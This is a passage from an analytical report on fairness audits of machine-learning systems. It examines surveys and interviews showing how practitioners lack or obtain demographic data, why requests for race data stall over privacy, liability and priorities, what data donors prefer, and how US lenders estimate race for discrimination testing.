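The first percentage is about 184 of the 267 respondents, and 70% of 184 is about 129 people, or 48% of all respondents. The published percentages are rounded, so the true count could be 128 or 130, but either is less than half of all respondents.

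The other 83 respondents didn't see this question, so 48% is only a lower bound on the share of respondents who would have liked such a tool. If all 83 had said yes, the share would have been 79%. They may have been less interested than the people who saw the question, but the published figures don't show that.

A footnote in *What We Can't Measure, We Can't Understand* cites this item as the view of "a majority of their survey respondents" without mentioning that only 69% of respondents saw the question. The mistake is easy to make, since the original sentence begins "A majority (70%) of survey respondents" and gives the 69% afterward. The tutorial slides by Holstein and colleagues leave out the same information for two other items. They report that 62% of respondents wanted help identifying relevant groups and 69% wanted tools against human bias, but only about four-fifths of respondents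 had seen each question.

The item also asks about tools for audits, whereas Lahoti and colleagues cited the study in support of a training method.

### Respondents wanted every tool

The 70% looks less distinctive beside the other results. For nine of the proposed tools or kinds of support, the paper gives both percentages.

| Tool or support | At least "Very" useful, among those asked | Share of respondents asked | Share of all 267 |
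|---|---|---|---|
| Audits without individual demographics | 70% | 69% | 48% |
| Reducing human bias in labelling or scoring | 69% | 79% | 55% |
| Pooling knowledge of fairness problems | 67% | 71% | 48% |
| Designing test sets | 66% | 70% | 46% |
| Identifying relevant groups | 62% | 80% | 50% |
| Finding other instances of a problem | 62% | 70% | 43% |
| Guiding data collection as it happens | 60% | 25% | 15% |
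| Comparing ways to fix a problem | 54% | 21% | 11% |
| Communication between model developers and data collectors | 52% | 79% | 41% |

The paper gives a single percentage for each of five more tools and resources. Four are tools to predict how a fix might harm users' experience (71%), simulate counterfactuals (68%), estimate how much more data a team needs (66%) and decide whether to work on the data or the model (63%). The fifth is resources such as ethical frameworks and case studies (55%).

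Each of the 14 had the support of most respondents who gave an opinion. The tool for missing demographics ranked second by this measure, but differences of a few points mean little with samples of this size. As a share of all respondents, its support was lower than that for tools against human bias and help identifying groups.

The top score, 71% for a tool to predict side effects, probably comes from far fewer people. The researchers asked about addressing fairness problems only if a respondent's team had already found some. They asked 63% of respondents whether their team had found any, and 49% of those, about 82 people, said yes. If only those people rated the side-effects tool, about 58 wanted it, less than half the number who wanted the tool for missing demographics.

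The survey was likely to produce high scores for every option. The options came from themes in the interviews, so respondents were rating help that other practitioners had already asked for. Respondents could also call every tool extremely useful without having to choose between them or pay for any. The results show broad interest in help with fairness, but they are weak evidence that missing demographic data was more urgent than the other problems.

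### Wanting a tool is not the same as being blocked

The respondents counted in the 129 may want an audit tool that works without individual demographics for different reasons. One team may have tried to compare error rates by race and found that it had no records. Another may have the records but prefer not to handle them, and a third may never have attempted an audit but like the idea.

A team may also lack the data and still see little use for such a tool, because it wants the real records or wouldn't trust the results. The hiring team lacked the data, built a tool and then rejected it. The number of blocked teams could therefore be higher or lower than the number of people who wanted help. To measure the number of blocked teams, a questionnaire would have to ask whether the respondent's team had tried to compare groups and failed for lack of demographic data. Holstein and colleagues report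 no percentage for such a question.

The study does report figures for other obstacles, some of which come earlier in the process. Asked how much their team prioritised fairness, 36% of respondents answered "Not at all", and only 21% chose "A lot" or "A great deal". Most interviewees said their organisations did not generally reward this work, and they often did it on their own initiative and in their own time. A team that gives fairness no priority is unlikely to find out whether it has the data for an audit.

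Few respondents said their teams regularly measured fairness. Of the about 69 people who saw the questions on fairness metrics and automated tests, roughly 16 said it was at least "Very" accurate that their team had such metrics, and 14 said the same of automated tests. Some interviewees had searched the research literature for metrics and found none that suited their product. Many metrics compare how a system distributes something limited, such as jobs or loans, so they are little help to a team whose search engine or chatbot repeats a stereotype.

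Other teams struggled even when they knew which group was affected. Customers complained that an image captioner recognised celebrities from some countries but often misidentified major celebrities from others. A developer said that adding more pictures sounded easy, but nobody on the team knew what all of these people looked like; the developer could recognise Beyoncé, for example, but not a celebrity from Taiwan.

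A web search team noticed that image results for "CEO" showed mostly white men and experimented with ways to change them. In user studies, many people considered it unethical for the company to be "manipulating" search results.

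## Thirty-eight interviews on why demographic data is hard to obtain

Holstein and colleagues asked about missing demographic data as one topic among many. McKane Andrus, Elena Spitzer, Jeffrey Brown and Alice Xiang focused on it in *What We Can’t Measure, We Can’t Understand*, which they presented at a conference in March 2021. They interviewed 38 people at 26 organisations about what happened when someone tried to use demographic data to check for bias. The Partnership on AI, a non-profit that gets part of its money from companies, funded the work.

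### Whom they interviewed

Of the 38 people interviewed, 34 worked at for-profit technology companies, and about 80% worked in the United States. Ten had technical jobs such as software engineer or data scientist, nine led larger teams, and seven managed products or projects. The other twelve were legal and policy staff, researchers and outside consultants, four of each. Five people worked in hiring, four in finance and four in healthcare, fields where practitioners could point to clear standards against discrimination. Most of the rest worked in general technology, social media, telecoms or advertising, where the rules are less clear.

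The researchers began with people in their own professional networks who seemed most likely to have tried fairness techniques. They also used mailing lists, news searches, referrals from interviewees, and LinkedIn's recruiting service to contact strangers. Participants had to have worked on detecting bias or know the policies or laws on demographic data, so the study was unlikely to include teams that had never thought of auditing their models.

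Each interview was a video call of 60 to 75 minutes. The interviewers asked people to describe successful and failed attempts to use demographic data, including what they had wanted, whether they could get it and who had to approve it. Legal and policy staff described the same process from the reviewer's side. These accounts come much closer to measuring blocked work than Holstein and colleagues' question about tools, because they cover what happened instead of what would be useful.

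The researchers first labelled a quarter of the transcripts without a fixed list of topics. They grouped the labels into themes, then applied and extended the resulting list across all the interviews. The themes all concerned challenges or constraints, so the analysis was better suited to finding obstacles than to recording how often requests went smoothly.

Almost every participant called access to demographic data a significant barrier. The researchers had looked for people who had tried to use such data, so this is weak evidence about practitioners in general. The study also gives few counts, so a reader can't tell whether an obstacle came up in five interviews or 25. It is most useful for its accounts of how the obstacles work.

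### Which data the practitioners had

Virtually every company that collected or commissioned its own data had people's gender and age, and often used both to look for bias. But few practitioners outside hiring, healthcare and some financial services had direct access to data on race, so most didn't try to check for racial bias. They still considered race important in every field. A product manager in social media said people asked "Where's race?" whenever the team presented an assessment.

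In US hiring, practitioners could often get data on gender and race, recorded in the categories of a federal reporting form, and used it to check the four-fifths rule. Healthcare organisations often needed demographic data for treatment anyway. Outside consultants and companies that sell software to other businesses generally had very little sensitive data.

### Why attempts to get data failed

Companies were more willing to hold data on gender and age than on race, partly because of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which gives extra protection to "special category" data. That category includes ethnic origin but not gender or age. Although most participants worked in the United States, their legal and privacy teams relied heavily on ideas from the GDPR. Few participants thought the regulation banned all collection of special category data, but many said the usual practice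 was to avoid the risk.

Privacy teams also followed the principle of collecting no more data than the company needs. A technical worker in social media described "deep conversations" with policy and legal staff, followed by talks with outsiders about whether the need to measure bias outweighed users' privacy concerns. Many participants recalled requests that stalled over whether the data was needed. Fairness teams have difficulty justifying these requests because they can't show that a disparity exists until they have the data.

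Guessing people's demographic groups didn't avoid the problem. A legal and policy worker said that under some laws it was unclear whether a company must include inferred data when a user asks for a copy of their records. If so, users might learn that the company had been guessing their race.

Fear of liability also discouraged teams. A product manager at a technology company said lawyers weighed the benefits of testing for bias against the risk that the results would leak or end up in a lawsuit. For example, if an employer calculated that group B's approval rate was only 70% of group A's and did nothing, a rejected applicant who sued could use the calculation to show that the employer knew. Without the group column, the employer couldn't have made the calculation. Participants worried most when nobody had a plan for fixing what an audit might find. Andrus and colleagues don't report any case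 in which an audit led to a lawsuit, so the interviews are evidence that companies fear liability, but not that the fear is justified.

The 1978 guidelines gave US employers a reason to keep records, but rules like these have little effect in other countries. A product manager in hiring described customers in another country who said that demographics were "not something that is important to us", and who were hard to interest in removing bias from a model. A legal ban on discrimination doesn't always lead to measurement either. A manager in finance said that regulators didn't enforce the ban on discriminating by sexuality because they knew the data was hard to get.

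Some fairness work failed because it didn't improve the metrics the company used to judge success. Several practitioners had to justify requests for better data by promising gains in key performance indicators, such as sales or overall accuracy. Suppose a product makes errors for 10% of users in group A and 20% in group B, and B makes up 5% of users. Halving B's error rate would matter a great deal to those users but lower the overall rate only from 10.5% to 10%. Practitioners in this position had to argue that serving the group better would benefit the company, and some said the company could abandon the work if they couldn't persuade it. In other cases, better data was too expensive or took too long to collect.

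Fairness teams also lacked an established way to get their recommendations adopted. Other teams had their own procedures for obtaining and using data, and it was unclear how much a fairness team could change them.

Companies also worried about publicity. A product manager imagined how the public would react to a question about race: "You're already in trouble with data. How can I trust you with this?" The company ruled out asking. Publicity could also prompt companies to collect data. Participants described companies starting small, controlled efforts after a biased service had attracted attention. A consultant said that, by then, complying with the law no longer seemed enough to the public.

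Even a company that is allowed to ask for demographic data might get few answers. A participant in finance said that federal law allowed optional demographic surveys but that response rates were incredibly low. The institution used the few answers only to check data from other sources. A manager in social media had asked users whether they would like to provide more demographic information, and the consensus was no. Users worried that the platform would use their answers to decide what not to show them.

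### Problems that remain once the data arrives

Several of the obstacles had little to do with access. Practitioners in US hiring, who often had race and gender data, complained about the categories. The product manager who had struggled to interest foreign customers said the official categories, six for race and two for gender, dated from the 1960s and didn't work for many people. The manager's company was looking for ways to collect more detail.

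More detailed categories are also a problem because they make each group smaller. A researcher who had to write a company's recommended list of categories said it could easily grow to 20 or even 100 entries. A healthcare manager worried that some patients gave answers so rare that each became a group of one, when a broader category might have shown how to help them.

The labels can also mislead analysts. One social media company recorded gender as male, female, custom or unknown. Its product manager warned colleagues that "custom" didn't necessarily mean non-binary, and that "unknown" covered both people who had declined to answer and people who had never answered.

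Someone must also decide which groups to compare. One product manager said this was very difficult because "almost nobody feels like they have the authority" to choose. Testing every combination would not solve this problem. Andrus and colleagues calculate that five attributes with four options each produce 4<sup>5</sup> = 1,024 combinations, so the employer with 1,000 applicants would have, on average, fewer than one person in each. Some teams instead used written complaints and comments from users to find the groups their systems served badly.

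Leaving the choice to lawyers or policy staff also had drawbacks. One researcher said that when they reported a product failing for a particular group, the policy team asked why anyone was testing for that, since the company had no policy on it. A substantial minority of participants had shelved work on groups they considered important because their organisations had other priorities. Companies also tended to focus on the law where they were based, and one manager called their understanding of which groups matter in other countries "pretty rudimentary".

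Finally, many teams didn't know what they would do if they found bias. They had few practical examples to follow, and research papers often didn't specify which kind of harm a technique was meant to reduce. Teams in hiring and finance were more confident because they could use established standards such as the four-fifths rule. Healthcare teams were also confident, because they could act outside the model. One model predicted worse outcomes from sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, for people who spoke English as a second language. The team found that part of the cause was a lack of information in Spanish. Deleting the language column to avoid discrimination would have made this cause harder to find.

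These later difficulties help explain the earlier ones, because a request for race data is easier to refuse if the team can't say which groups it will compare or what it will do about any gap it finds. Andrus and colleagues recommend that organisations settle on a goal for their fairness work, and give teams the power to pursue it, before they start collecting the data.

### How teams worked without the data

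Some practitioners used proxies as a rough warning. A company that doesn't know its users' incomes might compare error rates for free and paying subscribers. A large difference is a reason to investigate, although it might have nothing to do with income if paying customers get a better service. A small difference isn't reassuring, because both groups include people on low incomes, which hides part of the gap, as in the postcode example. The product manager in social media said the team was careful not to draw conclusions about the missing attribute itself. The researchers worry that people may stop being careful once a proxy becomes routine.

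Lenders had a standard method for inferring race. In other fields, practitioners who inferred demographics mostly did so for content, such as by classifying the skin tone in an image or predicting the gender of a text's author. A manager in hiring was "deeply opposed" to guessing applicants' groups. A technical worker in social media ruled out inferring race or sexual orientation without fully informed consent. Some participants thought estimates for a whole dataset, such as the percentage of women in it, might be less intrusive than a label for each person.

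In some audits, guessing users' demographics is arguably the right way to measure them. One consultant had worked on a system where users might treat each other differently based on perceived race. An audit of this would need to measure how other people see a user, which the user's own answer may not show. But the company would have had to guess the race of all its users, which clearly risked a backlash.

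Consultants who couldn't see a client's data sometimes used public datasets from a similar field. They could identify specific ways the client's system was likely to fail by combining these datasets with access to the system or knowledge of how it was built. The results may not hold for the client's own customers, as with the test data that New York allows.

One practitioner used no data and instead worked with subject experts and the client's employees to draw structural causal models, which are diagrams with arrows from causes to effects. For the employer's five-year rule, such a diagram might have one arrow from caring for children to a career break and another from the career break to rejection. It would show the employer where discrimination could enter and which records to examine, but not how many people the rule affects or whether the ratio is 0.70 or 0.95.

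The easiest workaround was to test for whatever attribute the company already had data on. A product manager in telecoms said the company wasn't allowed to collect other demographic data, so it prioritized gender "because we can do something about that". These audits may be sound, but a company that tests only for gender could easily mistake a good result for evidence that its system is fair in general.

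### Whether people would refuse to share

Many of these obstacles rest on a belief that people won't give companies their demographic data. One consultant doubted that any company would show millions of existing users a pop-up question about gender. Some platforms have since asked users to volunteer such data for fairness work, and *Auditing for Bias in Ad Delivery Using Inferred Demographic Attributes* (2024) gives Meta and LinkedIn as examples.

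He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026), in *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, asked job seekers whether they would donate their data for fairness audits. They surveyed 833 people in European countries where the GDPR applies and analysed 795 responses. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website for paid research studies, and paid each €2. The first batches of participants were mostly white, so the researchers recruited another 300 people who were not. About three-quarters of the final sample had a university education.

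The survey described a way to audit hiring systems through multi-party computation, which calculates a joint result from data that no single party can read. After a hiring decision, a candidate gives sensitive data to a trusted third party, which uses a random number to split each answer into two numbers. For example, if the code for group B is 2 and the random number is 57, the two numbers are 2 + 57 = 59 and 2 − 57 = −55. The third party keeps one and gives the other to the hiring company. Neither number alone reveals the candidate's group, but their average is 2, so the two organisations can jointly calculate each group's approval rate without revealing individual answers. Candidates still have to trust the third party at the start, since it creates both numbers.

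Participants chose five times between two versions of this arrangement and could reject both. They also ranked its features by importance and rated each option for a feature from −3 to +3. He and colleagues converted the average ratings to a 0–100 scale, where 50 is neutral.

| Feature | Lower-rated version | Higher-rated version |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | None: 40 | $5 gift card: 80 |
| Who helps store the data | Specialist company: 57 | Research centre: 77 |
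| Who runs the audit | Developer of the hiring system: 64 | Auditor or regulator: 74 |
| Protection | Anonymised and encrypted: 76 | Also split between organisations: 86 |
| Data requested | Demographic data only: 67 | Also hiring decisions and qualifications: 75 |
| Use of the data | Testing the system: 72 | Developing and testing it: 79 |

Most scores are above neutral, even for the less popular versions. People also preferred to give more data for more purposes, which suggests that asking for as little as possible doesn't always make a request more acceptable. The researchers suspect that people saw larger donations as more useful.

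However, the survey is good evidence about which conditions people prefer, but a weak test of how many would refuse to share their data. A score of 80 doesn't mean that 80% of people would share. Participants were told to give −3 to their least preferred option and +3 to their most preferred, so the 40 for no payment may largely show that people like gift cards. The best measure of refusal would be how often participants rejected both arrangements, but the paper doesn't give that figure. The rating questions were also about "personal data" in general, so nobody rated how willing they were to reveal their ethnicity. Before answering, all participants had read that donated data could make hiring fairer and had to pass a short test on the material.

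The apparent importance of payment depended on how participants were asked. They put it last when ranking the seven features directly, but it influenced their choices between complete arrangements more than any other feature.

For its *Demographic Data Study*, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, a UK government body, commissioned a poll of 4,046 adults in December 2022 and January 2023, weighted to represent the adult population. In the poll, 65% said they would be comfortable giving demographic information to a third party to help organisations check their services for fairness, and 10% said they would be uncomfortable. Only 36% were comfortable with an organisation predicting their characteristics from data it already held. A company that infers people's demographic characteristics to avoid the awkwardness of asking may therefore be choosing the method the public likes less.

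When the poll also asked people to choose between scenarios, they were least willing to have a large technology company hold the data, and chose scenarios with a national statistics agency about 13 percentage points more often. This fits with the interviews. The users who refused the social media manager's request were dealing with a platform that decides what they see, and the request, as the manager recalled it, didn't mention fairness.

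Both surveys record what people say they would do. *Data Donation* (Saldivar, Wulf and Castillo, 2025) reports what people did when researchers asked for their real CVs and, optionally, for their ethnicity, religion, sexual orientation and disability. Between June 2023 and May 2024 the researchers received 1,143 submissions, more than their target of 1,000. Of the 1,139 complete submissions, 229 (about 20%) came from people who said they belonged to a minority group, while the researchers put ethnic minorities at 3% of Europe's population. Another 192 donors (17%) identified as LGBTQ+. The researchers had worked with organisations close to these communities, which probably helped.

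The campaign shows that a trusted group can collect sensitive data from people who face discrimination. Its refusal rate is unknown because nobody knows how many people saw the appeal and ignored it. An employer would also need answers from its own applicants, whereas 78% of these submissions were in Spanish and highly qualified professions were overrepresented. A surplus of minority donors wouldn't by itself distort an audit, since the audit compares each group's approval rate. But the results could be distorted if approved and rejected applicants responded at different rates, as in the earlier example of the optional form.

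The belief that people will refuse to share demographic data seems too broad. Practitioners have good reason to expect a poor response when a technology company asks for sensitive data without a clear purpose, but less reason to expect one when an independent body asks for an audit.

### The case against collecting more

Andrus and colleagues say that simply making demographic data easier to collect should not be the next step, because many of the practitioners' concerns are about whether companies should have this data at all. They want clearer legal permission to use it for audits, together with updated protection against algorithmic discrimination. They also discuss privacy techniques and third parties, but warn that a third party would face the same hard questions about which groups to compare and what to do about any gap between them. They prefer an approach that gives the people who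 supply the data a say in how organisations use it.

Andrus and Villeneuve argue that collecting demographic data can harm the groups it is supposed to help. A record of someone's ethnicity or sexuality can help a person or a government discriminate against them. People who never shared their data can also be harmed, since data from some members of a group makes it easier to identify others. Broad categories can hide smaller groups, as when health statistics combine all Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders. A company that holds the data can also choose a definition of fairness that its own system meets.

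They also warn that organisations may reuse data for new purposes. The US government developed PATTERN, a tool that uses demographic data and criminal histories, to estimate prisoners' risk of reoffending and guide rehabilitation programmes. In March 2020 the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it when deciding whom to move to home confinement during the pandemic. In another case, the dating app Grindr shared users' HIV status with analytics firms, and far fewer users disclosed their status once this became known.

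Neither organisation had collected the data for a fairness audit, so these cases show the general danger of holding sensitive records more than any danger specific to audits. The closest evidence of that comes from the interviews, in which a few practitioners said they weren't confident that their own companies would use audit data only for audits. An outside consultant suggested that auditors could require companies to make enforceable public commitments not to use the data for anything else.

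Encryption would help with leaks and some kinds of misuse, but it doesn't give people control over the categories or the definition of fairness. Andrus and Villeneuve therefore favour data trusts and cooperatives, in which people pool their data and they or an independent trustee decide who may use it. They admit that companies have little reason to work with such bodies unless forced to, and they worry that payment would attract people who are already disadvantaged. In the 2026 survey, non-white participants gave basic anonymisation and encryption an average score of 80, compared with 74 among white participants, and were also more accepting of companies as auditors. The people with most to gain from an audit may therefore be more willing to accept weak protection, and He and colleagues caution that appeals for data should inform people rather than persuade them to set aside their privacy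 concerns.

Failing to collect demographic data can also do harm, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed. US health authorities asked for the race of everyone treated for symptoms, but state and local records frequently left it out. According to Andrus and Villeneuve, these gaps largely hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latino communities were. Opponents of collecting the data argued that without a commitment to reduce health inequalities, the figures would mainly encourage people to blame those communities. The disagreement is partly about how officials would use the data, and many of the interviewees couldn't predict how their own companies would use such data either.

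For some systems, critics think an audit addresses the wrong question. Partnership on AI's *Fairer Algorithmic Decision-Making and Its Consequences* gives the example of scores that help courts decide whether to jail people before trial. An audit can compare the scores' errors by race, but it can't settle whether courts should detain anyone on the basis of statistical correlations. The white paper argues that collecting demographic data in such cases will probably do more harm than good, because it draws attention to bias that looks fixable and away from the harm of using the system at all. That seems too strong as a general rule, because any opponents who wanted to show that the scores lead courts to jail one racial group unfairly often would need the same data.

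## Later studies that asked about fairness work in general

Andrus and colleagues looked for people who had tried to use demographic data, and almost all called access to that data a significant barrier. In four studies published since 2023 that asked about fairness work in general, practitioners hardly ever mentioned this problem. If it is widespread, some should bring it up even when researchers don't ask about it specifically.

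Three things could explain why missing demographic data goes unmentioned. The researchers may not have asked any question to which missing data could be an answer. The practitioners may have had the data. Or the practitioners may never have tried to compare groups, and so never found out that they lacked the data. Only the second explanation would suggest that missing data is uncommon.

### Questionnaires with no obvious place to report missing data

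Ferrara, Sellitto and colleagues (2023), in *Fairness-aware machine learning engineering*, surveyed 117 practitioners in May and June 2023. They recruited participants through Prolific, as He and colleagues did, and offered each $3.88. They asked which definitions of fairness participants found clear, useful and feasible, and how fairness compared with other qualities such as accuracy and security. They also asked when in a project fairness matters, which software tools help and who should be responsible. The topics they describe don't include whether teams had the data to compare groups.

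The feasibility ratings come closest to measuring whether missing demographic data blocks fairness work. A practitioner without demographic data might rate a comparison between groups as hard to put into practice, but so might one who has the data and finds the statistics difficult. One respondent wrote that some definitions can be unfeasible because of "the availability of the data". The comment was about definitions that require a model to treat similar people similarly, so the missing data could be the information needed to judge whether two applicants are similar, rather than their demographic group.

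Ferrara and colleagues removed 80 of their 197 submissions, including 32 from people who had never worked on a project where fairness was critical. Excluding those 32 makes sense in a study of experience with fairness, but it may have removed some of the people most relevant to this report. If a company gave up on an audit at the start because it had no ethnicity records, its staff could truthfully say they had never worked on such a project.

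Many of the remaining respondents probably had some demographic data. Eighty-six of the 117 had used at least one of the main types of fairness definition at work, and at least 60% had experience with each of five fairness tools. Respondents described using these tools to compare a model's predictions across demographic groups, which requires group labels, although some may have used public datasets. More than half (65) felt most confident about fairness in technical fields such as computer vision, networking and information systems, compared with 17 in economics, law and politics. Computer vision teams, like the one with the image captioner, can often build their own labelled test set.

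Voria, Sellitto and colleagues, from the same laboratory at the University of Salerno, ran a second survey through Prolific, with 155 practitioners, for *Fairness-Aware Practices from Developers’ Perspective*. They accepted people who had worked on machine learning but not specifically on fairness, which should have brought in more people who had never attempted an audit. Respondents rated 28 practices for how often they used them, how much each improved fairness and how much effort it took. To keep the task short, the researchers split the practices among three questionnaires, and each person could answer one or more.

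Respondents considered all the practices helpful, and on average they reported moderate use and moderate to high effort. Missing demographic data could have lowered some of the ratings for use. For example, a team without group labels can't balance a dataset between groups by repeating records from an underrepresented group. But a team that had labels and no time would also report low use, and the scale doesn't distinguish between the two reasons.

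The choice of practices also made missing data less likely to come up. Voria and colleagues took their 28 practices from a review of 135 research articles, whereas Holstein and colleagues took their options from interviews with practitioners. Veale and colleagues had criticised this kind of research for assuming access to protected characteristics. Some of the 28 practices involve choosing or combining datasets to represent sensitive groups better, but none is a way to audit a model without group labels.

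The researchers explained each practice with an example based on COMPAS, whose re-offending data includes race. For data balancing, the example was to increase the number of Black people in the dataset. Respondents therefore judged each practice in a case where the data already included race. They could raise other problems in an optional comment box at the end, but they would have had to think of missing data themselves.

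### Interviews about Dutch public services

Interviews give people more room to raise problems the researchers didn't anticipate. Ferrara and colleagues describe an earlier example, Madaio and colleagues' *Assessing the Fairness of AI Systems* (2022), which used interviews and workshops with 33 AI practitioners to learn about their processes, challenges and needs. Practitioners who explain step by step how they assess fairness have a chance to mention data they couldn't get.

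For *Analysing and Organising Human Communications for AI Fairness-Related Decisions*, Dankloff, Skoric and colleagues (2024) interviewed 11 people who had worked on public-sector algorithms in the Netherlands. The team recruited them through a collection of projects supplied by the Interior Ministry and through snowball sampling. Ten worked on social security and one on education. Fairness was a sensitive subject in this field because the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families of childcare benefit fraud, a scandal that led the government to resign in 2021.

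The interviewers asked whether anyone analysed the system for errors or bias and, if so, how. Their list of follow-up questions included whether there was a valid legal basis for processing personal data. An interviewee who had tried and failed to get ethnicity records could have said so in answer to either question, but Dankloff and colleagues report no such case.

However, the researchers were studying how developers, officials and others communicate. They sorted the difficulties into seven types, such as unclear roles, lack of feedback and misunderstood technical information, none of which was about access to data. If someone complained that lawyers had refused a request for ethnicity records, the researchers might have classified the complaint under "risk oversight", which covers legal and procedural problems, and not mentioned the records in their results.

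At least some of these projects involved checks for bias. One manager found it time-consuming to explain bias analysis to users and said that "even as an expert I sometimes don't understand it". Another, who had no technical background, relied on the technical team to judge error rates and bias. Dankloff and colleagues don't report which groups anyone compared or where the group labels came from, so these teams may have had demographic data, or they may have checked for something else.

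Checks after launch seem to have been rarer. A developer said the team didn't monitor what municipalities did with the model's results. Across all the interviews, the researchers counted 90 references to evaluating a system and 10 to monitoring it in use. A team that stops checking at launch won't find out whether it has the data to compare how real claimants fare.

Demographic data wouldn't have solved every problem these interviewees described. One adviser pointed out that a person counted as a "true positive" might have committed fraud or just been unable to fill in the forms correctly. If the records label both as fraud, an audit that relies on them will miss the error, as with the justice ministry's conviction records.

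### Interviews with people recruited without mention of fairness

Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025), in *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, took more care to reach people with no special interest in fairness. They recruited 26 practitioners through personal contacts and an open LinkedIn call. In their messages, they asked for people with experience in AI projects and did not mention fairness. The participants had worked on projects in 23 countries, mostly in teams of 4 to 12 people. The interviews lasted 45 minutes on average.

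Two of the 15 questions gave participants a direct opportunity to mention missing demographic data. The interviewers asked what limitations or challenges the team faced when identifying or applying fairness, and later what made fairness hard to validate. Problems with data were the most common answer to the first of these questions, given by 12 of the 26 participants.

Most of the examples were about who appeared in the data, not about missing group labels. An AI engineer in Ecuador said that a model recognised people with dark skin poorly because the American data didn't match the local population. The engineer's company had its own team to create and label more examples. The engineer already knew which group the model was failing, whereas a team without group labels may have plenty of pictures of everyone and still be unable to count the model's errors for each group.

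Two participants came closer to describing blocked access. A software engineer in finance said that only about 40% of the data from organisations such as banks was visible, and a consultant in marketing and real estate named restricted access as the main difficulty. Neither, as quoted, said that the hidden data included sex, race or age, though these could be cases where an organisation holds demographic data that the modelling team can't see.

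### The engineer who reported no challenges

One machine-learning engineer, who had worked in e-commerce and healthcare, said the team had removed "sensitive attributes like city and gender" and found the model "more fair without them". This engineer was the only one of the 26 interviewees who named no challenges in applying fairness when asked.

The team must have had data on gender to remove it, but Boufaied and colleagues don't report how the team decided that the model had become fairer. It may have used the data to compare results for men and women before and after the change. Or it may have treated the removal itself as the improvement, although the five-year employment rule shows that removing gender isn't enough. The engineer wouldn't have reported being blocked in either case.

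Another participant, a data scientist in telecommunications, described meeting the finance department to agree on fairness requirements, such as leaving "special abilities" (probably disability) out of the model. The tax modellers Veale and colleagues interviewed in 2016 had worked in much the same way. A team that sees fairness as choosing the right inputs can regard the lack of a demographic column as a success.

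### Participants who compared groups

A few participants clearly had group data. A data science manager who had worked in e-commerce, healthcare and social services broke down results by gender, age and region, and calculated several fairness metrics with Fairlearn, Microsoft's fairness tool. A professor working on healthcare had compared false positives between groups. These participants had no reason to report being unable to make such comparisons, though they may have lacked data on other characteristics.

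A research and development specialist tested a chatbot without needing any records about users. The team sent it the same query in versions for Christians and Muslims, and considered it fair if the results were equal. Generative AI has this advantage for auditors because they can often write the group into the prompt. As with fictional applications to a résumé scanner, the method can show that the chatbot reacts to the word "Muslim", but not whether Muslim users get worse answers to the questions they actually ask.

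### Most participants had no fairness metric

The interviewers also asked which metrics teams used to validate fairness. Boufaied and colleagues give two conflicting sets of counts.

| How the team validated fairness | Participants, main results | Participants, separate list of metrics |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit fairness metrics | 3 | 2 |
| Ordinary performance measures, such as accuracy | 11 | 16 |
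| Limited checks or none | 12 | 8 |

By either count, at least 23 of the 26 used no explicit fairness metric. One researcher said that a model trained on COVID-19 data was fair if its accuracy was above 80%. The employer's model in the earlier example would meet that standard. Of 1,000 applicants, it approved 410 who passed the skills test and rejected 405 who failed, so its accuracy was 81.5%. Yet it rejected capable applicants in group B twice as often as those in group A. Calculating accuracy doesn't require knowing anyone's group, so a team that relies on it won't notice that the group column is missing.

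The teams listed in the table as having no fairness metric may include some that wanted one but lacked the data for it. But the participants' explanations were mostly about priorities. One developer said fairness had not been a requirement. An AI engineer said, "we don't measure fairness", and that performance was the big concern. A researcher called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake". Sixteen of the 26 left fairness out of decisions about performance, usability and deadlines.

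Other recent interviews seem to fit this pattern. Boufaied and colleagues list four more interview studies from 2025, each with 16 to 22 participants, and cite three of them as also finding that practitioners prioritize other goals over fairness. In their review of earlier research, Boufaied and colleagues mention audits with limited demographic data only in connection with Holstein and colleagues.

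These results are compatible with what Andrus and colleagues heard. Suppose that 60 of 100 teams lack the demographic data for an audit, and only 20 of the 100 ever try one. If the data is missing equally often among those 20, 12 teams will find that they are blocked. Researchers will hear about the problem from 60% of teams if they interview only those that have tried an audit, but from 12% if they interview all 100. The other 48 teams without the data won't mention it because they have never needed it. To find them, researchers would have to ask every team what data it holds.

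## Interviews with US lenders, who must test for discrimination

Most of the practitioners Boufaied and colleagues interviewed used no fairness metric. American lenders often lack records of race too, but regulators have long expected them to test for discrimination. For *The Fair Lending Model* (2026), Black, Bogen and colleagues interviewed 35 people about how this testing works.

The researchers approached more than 100 people through their own contacts and snowball sampling. The participants came from dozens of organisations. Eleven were engineers, ten worked for third parties such as vendors, seven were lawyers and seven were regulators, though four had experience in two of these roles. The interviews lasted up to an hour. Engineers answered questions about techniques and metrics, and lawyers explained how the law on disparate impact shaped the testing.

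The researchers looked for people with experience of testing for discrimination, so lenders that did no testing would have been left out. They also interviewed nobody from smaller institutions or state regulators. The study is therefore better evidence of how lenders test than of how many do.

### What lenders may ask

Two federal laws forbid discrimination in lending. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers all credit, and the Fair Housing Act covers mortgages. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is mainly responsible for Regulation B, the detailed rules under the credit act.

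Mortgage lenders must ask applicants for their race, ethnicity and sex, although applicants can decline to answer. Under the Home Mortgage Disclosure Act of 1975, lenders also publish data on individual loans, which regulators and plaintiffs can use to look for discrimination.

A company that offers car loans or credit cards generally may not ask for an applicant's race or sex. Regulation B makes an exception for self-tests, in which a lender collects the data to check its own compliance and tells applicants that answering is optional. Black and colleagues therefore say that lenders may collect race data, but note that lenders that do so must by law test for discrimination.

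Separate rules require some small-business lenders to collect data about the owners of businesses that apply. The CFPB cut back these requirements in May 2026, according to its *12 CFR Part 1002*. Lenders no longer have to record the price of the loan, the reason for a refusal, or detailed subcategories of race and ethnicity. With the remaining data, an analyst could still compare approvals by race, but could not check whether some owners paid more for their loans.

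Regulators inspect lenders for discrimination whether or not the lenders hold demographic data, so a car lender could face questions about racial disparities even though it had never asked anyone's race. Examiners can visit a lender's offices without first receiving a complaint, whereas the EEOC relies almost entirely on complaints to enforce employment law.

### How lenders estimate race

Lenders usually estimate a person's race from their surname and address, using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding (BISG). The CFPB described the method in a 2014 white paper, and many interviewees called it an industry standard. One said in *The Fair Lending Model*, "it's not perfect, but we can all coalesce around [it]".

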